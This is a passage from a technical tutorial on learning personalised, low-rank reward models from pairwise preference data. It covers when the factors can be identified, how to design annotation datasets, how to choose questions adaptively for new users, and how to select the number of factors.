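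The simplest option is to generate several responses, score them on the K factors and return the one with the highest reward for the user. Shenfeld and colleagues did this in their study with human participants because they couldn't retrain GPT-4o or adjust its token probabilities. They asked it to revise a standard answer in many styles, then used each person's weights to select one of the revisions. If two people ask the same question, the service can reuse the responses and their factor scores. But if none of the generated responses has the style a user prefers, the user will not get that style, however accurate the weights are.

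## What must the data contain for the factors to be recoverable?

A population can have low-rank preferences that cannot be recovered from its data. Suppose half of a chatbot's users like long answers, half dislike them, and each user chooses accordingly 90 per cent of the time. The reward gap between a long answer and a short one is then ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.2, for the first half and −2.2 for the second. A single length factor with signed weights reproduces everyone's preferences, so the matrix of reward differences has rank one.

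If half of users prefer the longer answer 90 per cent of the time and the other half prefer it 10 per cent of the time, and each user compares one long answer with one short one, the long answer wins 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50 per cent of the time. The result would be the same if nobody cared about length. Adding a million more users who each make one comparison would not distinguish the two cases.

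Now suppose that each user makes two such comparisons. A user's choices agree if both follow the user's taste (probability 0.81) or if neither does (probability 0.01). They therefore agree 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for indifferent users, and a few dozen users are enough to detect the difference. But the analyst has to know which answers came from the same person, because the pooled answers still split 50-50.

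Opposing groups of unequal size are also hard to detect. If 60 per cent of users prefer longer answers and 40 per cent prefer shorter ones equally strongly, the pooled choices look exactly the same as if 20 per cent preferred longer answers and 80 per cent didn't care about length. This is true however much the answers differ in length, because the 40 per cent who prefer shorter answers cancel out 40 per cent who prefer longer ones.

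Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove a general version of the even split. If half of the users have weights β and the other half have −β, every pair of responses splits 50–50, whatever β is. One comparison per user therefore can't show whether people disagree about length, about formality or not at all.

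As in the Pell Grant example, pooled choices also hide how strongly people feel. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that such data contain only how often each response is chosen over each alternative. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, with two or more types of user, no method can learn from these data how responses rank by average reward without some information about the annotators.

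### Several answers from each user

With more factors, each user has to answer more questions. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, count them for the ideal point model, in which each response has d known features, each user has an ideal response, and a user's reward falls with the squared distance from that ideal. All users share a matrix M that determines how much each feature, and each pair of features, counts towards the distance. With length x as the only feature and an ideal length u, the reward is

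−m(x − u)² = −mx² + 2mux − mu².

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels out of comparisons. This leaves a term that all users share, −mx², and a personal weight of 2mu on length. With d features, the model has one shared function and d personal weights, so it has low rank, with at most d + 1 factors.

Canal and colleagues begin with an idealised case in which users report exact reward differences instead of choices. Each answer is then a linear equation. The matrix M contains D = d(d + 1)/2 unknown numbers, and each of the N users adds d more. To find them all, we need at least

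- d answers from every user, because nobody else's answers depend on that user's ideal point,
- d + D/N answers per user on average, and
- D + d + 1 different responses.

For six features and 100 users, this means at least six answers from each user, 621 answers in total, and 28 responses. For 50 features and the same number of users, it means an average of 63 answers per user and 1,326 responses.

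Data can meet all these minimums and still allow several solutions, as Canal and colleagues show with a constructed example. They also give a design that works with the minimum numbers, in which each question includes at least one response that no earlier question used.

Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, prove that in this model even a very large number of users can't make up for having few answers from each, unless the responses have some special structure. If each user gives d or fewer exact answers, even infinitely many users reveal nothing about M. Each user who gives d answers adds d equations but also d unknowns, the coordinates of their ideal point. For any wrong matrix M′, we can therefore find an ideal point for each user that makes M′ fit their answers.

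The same counting applies to factors and user weights. If each user gives K or fewer exact answers, almost any K factors will fit those answers with suitable weights. In the length example, where K = 1, one answer per user was useless but two were enough.

This argument lets each user's ideal point take any value, so it leaves out the information gained by assigning questions at random. With random assignment, the people who answer one question resemble the people who answer another. If users reported exact reward differences, the average answer to a question would then depend only on M and the average user, and enough different questions would determine M even with one answer per user. But real users only give choices, and in the length example the average choice showed none of the disagreement.

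Wang, So and Vinayak found another way to learn from few answers per user if the responses fall into categories and vary in only a few ways within each category. Suppose there are 100 features, but the responses in each category vary along only five dimensions. Each user can then answer about six questions in one category instead of more than 100 across all of them. We can learn up to 15 of the 5,050 numbers in M from each category, so we need at least 337 categories to find the whole matrix. With fewer, we learn how people judge responses within each category but not everything about how they compare responses across categories.

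Chatbot logs may contain fewer than six answers per user. Aiyer and Shao (2026) note in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that an early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. They also show that ranking models by average reward requires less data than finding factors. If the smallest difference between two models' average rewards is Δ, it is enough for each user to repeat the same comparison a number of times proportional to log(1/Δ), and one of their algorithms needs only a constant number of repetitions on average. These results assume bounded rewards and independent answers from a Bradley-Terry model of known steepness.

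### Links between users

Even many answers per user won't reveal the factors if no two users judge the same prompts. Suppose that Ana and Ben judge different prompts and that a factor can give any score to any response. Then a single factor fits all the data if its scores equal Ana's rewards on her responses and Ben's rewards on his, and both users have a weight of one. The same construction works for any number of users, so such data can't show that any of them disagree.

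The most direct remedy is for users to judge items from a common set, which lets the method in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) use one person's choices to predict another's. The users can judge different pairs from that set. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) assumes only that each user has some chance of comparing any two items in a common pool. If the pool contains 1,000 responses and each user compares 50 random pairs, two users will almost never judge the same pair, but they will have judged about nine of the same responses.

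PRISM has no such pool because different users did not judge the same prompts, so Shenfeld and colleagues could not use it directly for PReF. Following the published PERSONA protocol, they added judgements from language models acting as users until each prompt had preferences from 50 users. The links between users in this version therefore come from simulated answers. If the language model relies on stereotypes, the users may seem to differ in fewer ways than the real people do.

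Shenfeld and colleagues call the learning problem ill-posed unless several users have judged the same pair of responses. This is true if the factors can give any score to any response, but if scores depend on features that responses share, users can be compared even when they judged different pairs. Suppose Ana prefers the more formal of two legal letters and Ben prefers the less formal of two recipes. If the embedding represents formality by the same direction in letters and recipes, the model can learn that Ana and Ben have opposite tastes in formality.

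But Ana and Ben may not disagree at all. Perhaps everyone likes formal letters and informal recipes, and Ana happened to ask about a letter. When people choose their own prompts, differences between people are mixed up with differences between topics. Giving everyone the same prompts separates the two, and so does assigning prompts at random.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) built the Community Alignment dataset partly to provide this overlap. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, they compare it with PRISM and with HH, an older dataset of comparisons for training helpful and harmless assistants.

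| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Separates the data by annotator | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

We can't fit user weights to HH, because we don't know which choices came from the same person. We can fit them to PRISM, but only through shared features. Community Alignment links choices made by the same person and also links different people who judged the same responses, although annotators wrote their own prompts after the first turn of each conversation.

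### Users with different weights

Overlap makes a factor recoverable only if users in the sample weight it differently. If they all give warmth the same weight, warmth becomes part of the shared direction. If everyone who likes detail likes warmth to the same degree, the data determine only the sum of the two, and the model will fail for someone like Ana, who wants detail alone.

Small panels can easily miss a factor. Suppose 1 per cent of the population dislikes warmth. The chance of including at least one such person is 5 per cent with five annotators, 63 per cent with 100 and 95 per cent with 300. Even if the panel includes one, that person's answers may not be enough to separate a dislike of warmth from their other tastes. Balancing a sample by age, gender and country helps only if tastes differ between these groups.

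### Responses that differ along the factors

We learn little about people's tastes from their choices between similar responses. In the length example, suppose the two answers differ in length by only a tenth as much, so the reward gap is 0.22 instead of 2.2. Each user then follows their taste only 55 per cent of the time, and a user's two choices agree 50.6 per cent of the time. To distinguish this from 50 per cent by two standard errors, we need about 28,000 users instead of 10.

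Zhang, Milli and colleagues studied whether language models provide enough variety. They prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations, with three responses to each. Two expressed opposite values and the third was balanced. For 70 per cent of the prompts, the values came from two dimensions that Inglehart and Welzel found in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression.

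The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the prompts and chose among the three responses and a default response from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers excluded choices of the default response, scored the rest as 1 for secular or self-expression values, 0.5 for balanced and 0 for traditional or survival values, and averaged the scores for each person. Scores in every country clustered around the middle, but a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of values.

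The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the same scales. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell in the secular, self-expression quadrant. Only 41 per cent of people scored at least as high as the lowest model scores on both dimensions.

This comparison favours the people, because they chose from responses designed to differ while the models wrote freely. Averaging a model's answers could also hide their variety. More direct evidence comes from sets of four responses sampled from the same model, the kind of choice annotators often see. Averaged across models, only 15 per cent of these sets contained a traditional response and 30 per cent contained one expressing survival values. Making the sampling more random did not consistently help.

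The figures rose to 60 and 53 per cent when the researchers told a model to write four responses together "that represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. At these rates, someone who made 19 choices would see a traditional response about 11 times instead of three.

To test the effect on learning, the researchers kept PRISM's prompts and compared three sets of responses: ordinary samples from one model, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from one model. GPT-4o chose the response that better expressed a given value, such as tradition, and the researchers fine-tuned models on these choices. Models trained on either of the first two sets beat their original versions on that value only about half the time, so the training had barely changed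 them. Models trained on the negatively correlated samples won about 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

GPT-4o both made the choices and graded the results, and each training set reflected a single value. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary responses can vary too little to teach a model even one taste. It did not test whether more varied responses would let us recover several factors from a mixture of real users. Responses generated by asking for "diverse values" may also vary little in humour or layout, and the fitted factors would then miss differences in users' tastes for these.

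### Choices among three responses

A single choice among three responses can reveal a division among users that a single pairwise comparison does not show. Suppose our users see a short, a medium and a long answer, with a reward gap of 2.2 between answers adjacent in length. In the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of choosing a response is proportional to e raised to its reward.

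| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who like length | 1% | 10% | 89% |
| Users who dislike length | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| Both groups pooled | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| Indifferent users | 33% | 33% | 33% |

When all three answers are offered, the medium one wins only 10 per cent of the time, compared with a third if people were indifferent. This could happen because everyone dislikes medium answers or because the population is divided. Offering only the short and medium answers distinguishes the two explanations. If everyone shared one reward function, removing the long answer would not change the odds between the other two, so the medium answer would win 18 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent in the divided population.

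Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from a 2012 paper by Fox and colleagues. Each user's reward is again a weighted sum, with weights β on known features. With infinitely many users who each make one choice, the data determine the entire distribution of β under four conditions:

- Each user chooses from at least three responses.
- Very large weights are rare enough for the distribution's moments to determine it. Normal and uniform distributions satisfy this condition.
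- The responses' features can take any value in some region around zero, so the responses vary in every direction.
- A user's weights are independent of the prompts and responses that the user sees.

If the weights vary in only K directions, we can recover the factors from those directions, apart from the choice of axes. But we learn only how tastes are distributed in the population, and we can infer little about any particular user's weights from one choice. The third condition is also hard to meet for text, because language models often give similar responses to the same prompt.

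Chidambaram and colleagues prove that binary comparisons are insufficient when each user gives one answer, but they claim this for any finite number of answers per user. Under the other three conditions, two comparisons per user are enough if the pairs vary and we know which answers came from the same user. The average answers determine the odd moments of the weights, such as the mean, and the products of each user's two answers determine the even moments, such as the variance. Choices among three options are therefore most useful when users answer only once.

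Their experiment tested this situation with three types of simulated user, two of which had exactly opposite personalities. Each user made one choice between two or three short phrases. The method then sorted users into types and trained a language model for each type. When users chose among three phrases instead of two, accuracy rose from 51.5 to 58.4 per cent for one of the opposite types and from 55.0 to 58.4 per cent for the other, but fell from 65.1 to 63.4 per cent for the third type.

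Weighted by group size, accuracy was about 60 per cent with three-way choices and 58 per cent with two-way choices, the same as a single model for everyone. Models trained on plentiful data with the true types known reached between 71 and 77 per cent, so one three-way choice per user achieved only a small part of the possible improvement over a single model.

### Noise, ties and unclear instructions

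People can give different answers without having different tastes. They may choose carelessly, find two responses equally good or interpret the instructions differently. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out which of these explanations the data can distinguish.

For a single question, they code a choice of the first response as +1, a choice of the second as −1 and a response such as a tie or refusal as 0. Let m be the average answer that a person would give if we could ask the question many times. Three quantities then describe the population:

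- μ is the average of m over all people, which measures the overall preference.
- τ is the variance of m between people, which measures persistent disagreement.
- α is the share of answers that are neither +1 nor −1.

Saravanan and colleagues assume that people who have no preference toss a fair coin when forced to choose. One forced choice per anonymous person then determines μ but neither τ nor α. If the choices split evenly, everyone may be choosing at random (τ = 0, α = 0), two camps may firmly disagree (τ = 1, α = 0), or nobody may have a preference (τ = 0, α = 1). Even if 70 per cent choose the first response, τ can be as high as 0.84, or α as high as 0.6, though not both at once.

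Asking people the same question twice makes τ recoverable, because the probability that two different people disagree, minus the probability that one person gives two different answers, equals τ/2. In the length example, m is 0.8 for half of the users and −0.8 for the rest, so τ is 0.64. Two people disagree 50 per cent of the time and one person's answers differ 18 per cent of the time, so the difference is 0.32, which is τ/2.

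An option to abstain reveals α, and data of both kinds determine all three quantities. The training method must also use the ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It replaces the Bradley-Terry model with either of two older models that give ties their own probability. In translation and summarisation, adding labelled ties to the training data did not harm the performance of these versions, but adding the same pairs harmed that of standard DPO.

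Repeating a question can overstate persistent disagreement, because the formula assumes that remembering the first answer doesn't affect the second. Asking a different question about the same trait reduces this problem. A factor model also needs such questions to determine the number of factors, because τ for a single question shows that people disagree but not whether the same people disagree in the same way on other questions.

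Annotators can also disagree persistently because they interpret "better" differently, even if they share the same values. Suppose half of them take it to mean more thorough and the other half take it to mean quicker to read. Each group will answer consistently but disagree with the other, and a low-rank model will find a factor that represents the difference in interpretation. Repeats and abstentions can't rule this out. We could instead give clearer instructions to a random half of the annotators and see whether τ falls.

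Estimating τ separately for every question takes a lot of data. Suppose τ and α for one question are each at least 0.1 from a chosen threshold, and we want to know with 95 per cent confidence which side each is on. Saravanan and colleagues' guarantee then requires about 61,000 single answers, 15,000 repeated pairs and 1,000 answers with an option to abstain. Their simulations needed only 512 single answers and at most 64 of each of the other kinds per question, but the simulated answers followed the model exactly.

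### A checklist for a planned dataset

- Give each annotator an anonymous identifier and store it with every answer.
- Choose the largest number of factors K that you want to test, and collect well over K comparisons from each annotator on varied pairs.
- Have all annotators judge a common set of prompts and responses, and assign some of the other prompts at random.
- Run a pilot to check that annotators disagree with each other more than they disagree with themselves.
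- Measure how much the responses to each prompt differ on the traits you care about, and replace those that are too similar.
- Include some choices among three or more responses, especially if many people will answer only once.
- Allow annotators to abstain, and ask whether the responses were equally good, impossible to compare or unsuitable.
- Repeat some questions after a delay, with the responses in a different order.
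- Before paying for the full dataset, simulate users with known factors, give them the planned questions and check whether your method recovers those factors.

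## How few answers place a new user, and how many factors does that allow?

Once we have fixed the factors, a new user adds only K unknown weights. Suppose the user has answered n questions, and let d_s be the K factor differences between the preferred and the rejected response in question s. The best weights maximise

ℓ(w) = Σ_s ln σ(w · d_s) − (β/2)‖w‖²,

where β sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. This is the logistic regression described earlier, now with a penalty. (Shenfeld and colleagues print the penalty with a plus sign, but the rest of their derivation needs a minus.)

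We need the penalty when answers are few. If a user picks the warmer response in both questions about warmth, the unpenalised likelihood keeps rising as the weight on warmth grows, so no finite weight maximises it. If the responses in each question differ by 1 on warmth, β = 1 gives a weight of about 0.67, while β = 0.02 gives about 3.4. We can infer from the answers only that the weight is probably positive, and the penalty determines its size.

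### Twelve answers for six weights

The information matrix measures how precisely the answers determine the weights:

H(w) = Σ_s p_s(1 − p_s) d_s d_sᵀ + βI, where p_s = σ(w · d_s).

The inverse of H approximates the covariance of the estimated weights, and the square roots of its diagonal entries are their standard errors. With only a dozen answers the approximation is rough, but it shows which questions are worth asking. We can leave out the penalty for now and scale the factors so that each weight has a standard deviation of 1 across users.

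Suppose there are six factors and 12 questions, two on each factor. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, one answer adds at most a quarter of the squared factor difference to the information about that factor's weight. If the responses differ by 1 unit, two answers add at most 2 × 1/4 = 0.5, which leaves a standard error of at least 1/√0.5 = 1.4 on each weight. Users differ by only 1, so it would be better to ignore the answers and assume the new user is average. If the responses differ by 3 units, two answers add at most 2 × 9/4 = 4.5, and the standard error can fall to about 0.5.

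It falls that far only for a user who hardly cares about the factor. The table gives the standard error after two answers for users with different weights.

| Difference in each question | True weight 0 | True weight 1 | True weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 48 |

When two responses differ by 3 units, a user with a weight of 2 has a reward gap of 6 between them and chooses the higher-reward response 99.8 per cent of the time. A user with a weight of 4 would give almost identical answers.

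An answer is most informative about the size of a non-zero weight when the reward gap is about 2.4. Even at that gap, two answers leave a standard error slightly larger than the weight. Reducing the standard error to half the weight takes about nine answers per factor, or about 55 for six factors.

We can learn the sign of a weight from far fewer answers than its size. If the weight is 1 and the responses in each pair differ by 3 units, two answers will both match the user's taste 91 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for a difference of 1 unit. A few answers can therefore place a user only when the responses in each pair differ greatly, and even then they show what the user likes and dislikes more reliably than how much.

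A pair can also contrast strongly by differing on several factors at once. The total information about the weights is at most a quarter of the sum of the squared lengths of the difference vectors. A pair that differs by 1 unit on each of the six factors has a squared length of 6. Twelve such pairs, chosen so that the factors vary independently, could reduce every standard error to about 0.6.

Working out someone's full ranking takes far more answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) includes a test that treats viewing records from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, as the true preferences of 780 people for 40 videos. The researchers simulated about 390 comparisons per person, then calculated 95 per cent confidence intervals for the videos' ranks.

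For one user, the interval for a video ranked 13th or 14th ran from 2nd to 20th. The interval for another video ran from 34th to 38th and missed its true rank of 33rd. These intervals are meant to contain the true ranks of all 40 videos at once, which is more demanding than predicting a single choice.

### Choosing the next question

PReF chooses each question in light of the user's earlier answers. For a possible pair with factor differences d, Shenfeld and colleagues ask how far the predicted reward gap could be from the true one if the weights can lie anywhere in a confidence set around the current estimate. The largest possible error is

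ζ √(dᵀH⁻¹d),

where ζ is the same for every pair. Among vectors d of a given length, this is largest for the eigenvector of H⁻¹ with the largest eigenvalue, which is the direction that earlier answers have determined least.

For example, suppose a user has answered four questions about detail and one about warmth, all with unit differences and even odds. The information is 4 × 1/4 = 1 for detail and 0.25 for warmth, so H⁻¹ has entries of 1 and 4. Leaving out ζ, a unit difference in detail scores 1, an equal mixture of detail and warmth scores 1.6, and a unit difference in warmth scores 2. The next question should therefore compare a warm response with a cold one that is equally detailed.

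PReF starts with a random question. After each answer, it refits the weights and finds the top eigenvector ν of H⁻¹. It can then steer a language model to write one response with factor scores near ν/2 and another with scores near −ν/2. The theoretical value of ζ grows like e^K, which is about 400 for six factors, so it is too loose to show when to stop asking questions. The choice of question doesn't depend on ζ, because ζ multiplies every candidate's score equally.

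The rule ignores how predictable the next answer is. If the fitted weight on detail is 2 and the pairs differ by 3 units, another answer about detail adds only 0.02 to the information, while an answer about warmth at even odds adds 2.25. The uncertainty about detail stays high, so the rule can keep selecting questions whose answers we can already predict. Multiplying the squared score by p(1 − p) would lower their priority.

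In Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison, 15 chosen questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. They don't say whether they used PRISM or Attributes (their dataset of 84 simulated users), but language models supplied the preference labels in both.

On Attributes, PReF reached an AUC of 77 per cent after five answers, 83 per cent after ten and 85 per cent after 20. AUC measures how well a model separates pairs in which the user chose the first response from pairs in which they chose the second, and guessing gives 50 per cent. The caption of the results table calls these figures win rates, but the text calls them AUC. Variational preference learning scored 78 per cent after five answers and 80 per cent after both ten and 20. A reward model trained on one user's answers alone needed more than 500 answers.

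These users were unusually easy to place because there were only 84 kinds of user, and seven noiseless yes-or-no answers can distinguish 128. The responses also contrasted on the same traits. Real users don't come from a list of 84 types. Eldagla and colleagues found that weights fitted to a few answers did not help on Community Alignment, and Shenfeld and colleagues used 15 chosen questions per person in their study with human volunteers.

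### Borrowing from other users

PReF fits each new user's weights separately and uses other users' data only through the factors. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) proposes VRF, which also learns from earlier users how to turn answers into weights.

VRF trains a small network, the encoder, to convert each comparison into a normal distribution over a 64-dimensional space. It then combines the distributions, weighting each in inverse proportion to its variance. In one dimension, if one answer gives a position of 1 with variance 1 and another gives 3 with variance 4, the combined position is 1.4 with variance 0.8.

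Each factor also has its own normal distribution in this space. VRF measures the distance from the user's distribution to each factor's, counting differences in both position and spread, and converts the distances into simplex weights that favor nearby factors. VRF learns the encoder and the factors' positions from everyone's data, so a user with one answer starts near positions that suited earlier users with similar answers.

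VRF's training loss makes predictions less confident when a user's factors give conflicting scores for a pair. For example, if a user weights two factors equally, and one scores the first response 4 higher than the second while the other scores it 2 lower, the average gap is 1. That would normally give a 73 per cent chance that the user prefers the first response. The weighted variance of the two gaps is 9, so VRF divides the average by √(1 + 9π/8), which lowers the chance to 62 per cent. This reduces the influence of such pairs on training but doesn't change which response has the higher reward.

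The table gives VRF's held-out accuracy on new users from three sources, in per cent, averaged over five runs. PersonalLLM users are simulated mixtures of ten reward models, while TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) and PRISM contain real people's judgements.

| Test | Answers per new user | One shared model | LoRe | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse users | 9 | 90.5 | 88.6 | 95.1 |
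| PersonalLLM, similar users | 9 | 94.6 | 92.5 | 96.4 |
| TL;DR | 50 | 60.4 | 61.0 | 62.4 |
| PRISM | 9.6 | 60.2 | 59.7 | 61.6 |

VRF beat the shared model by 4.6 points for diverse simulated users, but by only 2.0 and 1.4 points for real people. On PRISM, its lead over PAL, the next best method in this test, was largest (1.9 points) when each user had given a single answer.

On the most diverse PersonalLLM users, PReF did worse than a shared model when it had few answers from each new user. For users whose 45 comparisons had helped to fit the factors, PReF scored 94.4 per cent, four points above the shared model. For new users with nine answers, it scored 81.1 per cent, nine points below the shared model. The shared model did equally well on both groups, so the new users' choices were not harder to predict, and PReF's lower score probably came from errors in their weights.

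VRF's gains on PRISM depend on its training loss and a penalty that keeps the factors apart, as well as on its distribution over users. Replacing the training loss with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss lowered accuracy for new users to 58.1 per cent, below the shared model's 60.2. Removing the penalty had almost the same effect. Averaging the answers equally instead of weighting them by precision reduced accuracy by only one point.

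In three of four tests, VRF's predicted probabilities were also closer to the observed share of choices than the shared model's. On PRISM, the average gap was 0.027 for VRF and 0.084 for the shared model. On TL;DR with 150 training comparisons per seen user, VRF's gap was slightly larger, at 0.122 compared with 0.116.

VRF's formula for uncertainty does not directly account for disagreement between a user's answers. Two answers that suggest positions of 3 and −3, each with variance 1, give a combined variance of 0.5, and so do two answers that both suggest 3. A user with conflicting answers therefore gets a higher uncertainty than a consistent user with the same number of answers only if the encoder gives the individual answers larger variances. The researchers present a user with varied preferences whose uncertainty was higher than that of a more consistent user with the same number of answers,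 but disagreement between the answers cannot directly produce this difference.

VRF took 0.6 milliseconds to calculate a new user's weights after the language model had processed the answers, while the methods that fit weights by gradient descent took 83 to 114 milliseconds. For a million users, VRF would take 10 minutes and PReF more than 30 hours. A better solver could probably narrow the gap, because a logistic regression with six unknowns is a very small problem.

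### Missing factors and noisy weights

A model with too few factors has an error that more answers can't remove, but each extra factor adds a weight to estimate from the same answers, which increases the estimation error. We can compare the two errors with a simple calculation.

The model starts from the shared reward and adds factors for the ways users depart from it. The variance of factor k's contribution to the reward gap, over all users and pairs, is λ_k. Leaving out factor k adds λ_k to the average squared error in the predicted gap. Including it and fitting its weight to n random answers adds at least 4/n instead. The 4 arises because the information in each answer is at most 1/4. The size of the factor differences cancels out, because pairs with larger differences determine the weight better but also increase the effect of any error in the weight on the predicted gap.

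The total error for K factors is therefore at least

λ_(K+1) + λ_(K+2) + … + 4K/n.

Suppose the values of λ start at 1 and halve each time. The table shows the total error for different numbers of answers.

| Factors added | Error from missing factors | Total with 10 answers | Total with 40 answers | Total with 400 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
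| 4 | 0.13 | 1.73 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 2.82 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 0.00 | 4.80 | 1.20 | 0.12 |

For the same population, the best number of factors is two with 10 answers, four with 40 and seven with 400. With 10 answers, using seven factors is worse than using none. In general, a factor is worth including only if λ_k is greater than 4/n, which is 0.4 for 10 answers and 0.1 for 40. Well-chosen questions lower this threshold, so if 15 of them are as good as 40 random ones, they allow the same number of factors.

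Shenfeld and colleagues varied the number of factors on PRISM, using simulated labels and 40 answers per user. AUC improved little beyond six factors, the number they used in their other PRISM experiments. The best number might have been lower with fewer answers per user and higher with more.

VRF was tested with 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 factors. It did best with 12 on PRISM and with 8 on TL;DR and PersonalLLM, and accuracy fell slightly with more. The two PRISM results differ partly because VRF used people's own judgements and simplex weights, while PReF used simulated judgements and signed weights. On PersonalLLM, eight factors were enough for users built from ten reward models. None of these numbers measures the rank of human preferences.

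LoCo-RLHF avoids part of the trade-off because it calculates a new user's weights from their features, without any answers. The number of factors it can support depends instead on the training data. Lee and colleagues' bound on the error in the parameter matrix grows with the square root of Kσ₁/σ_K, where σ₁ and σ_K are the matrix's largest and smallest non-zero singular values. Adding a fourth singular value of 0.05 to a matrix with singular values 1, 0.5 and 0.25 makes the bound 2.6 times as large. A weak factor therefore takes more training data to learn, even though new users don't have to answer any questions.

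### Why the singular values of labels mislead

A popular shortcut is to plot the singular values of the table of choices and look for an elbow, the point where the curve flattens. Shenfeld and colleagues found one near six, where AUC also stopped improving, and suggest using the elbow to choose K. But as we saw earlier, this method can overestimate the number of factors when the labels are binary.

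Suppose there are two factors, and users' weights and pairs' factor differences point in every direction equally often. Everyone always picks the response with the higher reward. If we code the choices as +1 and −1, each entry is the sign of cos θ, where θ is the angle between the user's weights and the pair's differences. This has the Fourier series

(4/π)(cos θ − cos 3θ/3 + cos 5θ/5 − …).

Each term gives two equal singular values, so the values are proportional to 1, 1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/5, 1/5, 1/7 and so on. If we kept every component at least a fifth as large as the first, we would count six factors when there are only two. This example has no noise, and the extra components come entirely from turning rewards into choices.

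*Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* notes that the logistic function also changes the space that the components span, so the leading components of the probabilities may not align with the factors. The paper approximates the table of probabilities with R components. The largest error in any entry shrinks as R^(−s), where s is a measure of smoothness divided by twice the number of hidden item features. With six features and a smoothness of 12, s is 1, so doubling R halves the error. R therefore depends on the accuracy we want and is not the number of factors.

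The method in that paper estimates the table of probabilities with a nuclear-norm penalty, then converts it to log-odds. Inference about individual users requires the rank of the log-odds table. The theory assumes this rank is known, but the researchers refer to existing methods for estimating it.

The position of an elbow also depends on how much data we have. In the PRISM experiment, 50 of 1,500 simulated users judged each pair, so about 97 per cent of the table was empty. Compared with that table with its empty cells set to zero, a full table would have singular values 30 times as large for real factors, but at most about 5.5 times as large for random noise. A weak factor hidden in the noise could then emerge and move the elbow.

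### Choosing K in practice

The most direct test is to see how well each K predicts the choices of unseen users:

1. Set aside a group of users. Fit the factors to everyone else, once for each K, and include a shared model with no personal factors.
2. Fit each set-aside user's weights to as many answers as a real new user will give.
3. Calculate the average of −ln p on that user's other answers, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the user made.
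4. Pick the smallest K whose average is within about one standard error of the best.
5. Measure the final model on another group of users.

It also helps to test new users on prompts that weren't used for training or for fitting their weights. Shenfeld and colleagues divided their data into four parts: training data, the same users with new prompts, new users with the same prompts, and new users with new prompts. They fitted new users' weights on the third part and tested them on the fourth.

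The likelihood is better for this purpose than accuracy, which ignores how confident a prediction is, but differences in likelihood can be small. When errors are small, a squared error of E in the reward gap raises the average loss by at most about E/8, so going from two factors to four in the 40-answer column above (0.70 to 0.53) changes the loss by only about 0.02.

With Lee and colleagues' penalty for extra parameters, a model can include a factor that is real but not useful for new users who answer ten questions. In their simulation with 10,000 comparisons, the threshold for accepting a fourth factor corresponds to a λ of about 0.03. If we had to learn the weight of a factor at that threshold from a new user's answers, including it would help only after about 125 random answers.

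Shuffling the answers can show whether people's choices differ in any stable way. For each pair of responses, we randomly reassign the answers among the users who judged it. This preserves how many people chose each response but breaks the link between a user's answers to different questions. We then subtract each pair's average answer, compute the singular values, and repeat the process many times. A component of the real data is unlikely to be noise if its singular value exceeds 95 per cent of the corresponding shuffled values.

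This test removes some false factors but not those created by the logistic function. In the two-factor example, the third to sixth components would pass too if the table were large enough. The test also requires several users to have judged the same pairs. When they haven't, we can shuffle users' identities among comparisons on similar topics, refit the model, and check whether it predicts held-out choices better with the real identities than with the shuffled ones.

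The last approach is to keep many factors and **shrink their weights** instead of choosing a sharp cut-off. With the right amount of shrinkage, factor k contributes an error of

λ_k(4/n) / (λ_k + 4/n),

which is smaller than both the error from leaving it out and the error from fitting it without a penalty. For the population in the table above, the total error would be about 0.87 with 10 answers and 0.39 with 40. The best sharp cut-offs gave 1.30 and 0.53.

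To do this, we estimate the average weights w̄ and their covariance Σ from seen users, then replace PReF's penalty with

½(w − w̄)ᵀΣ⁻¹(w − w̄).

With a penalty that pulls a new user's weights toward the average, a user who has answered nothing gets the average weights, and so the shared model's predictions. PReF's penalty would set all of that user's weights to zero. Under the first penalty, it takes strong evidence to move a new user's weight on a factor where people barely differ, and rotating or rescaling the factors doesn't change the predicted rewards.

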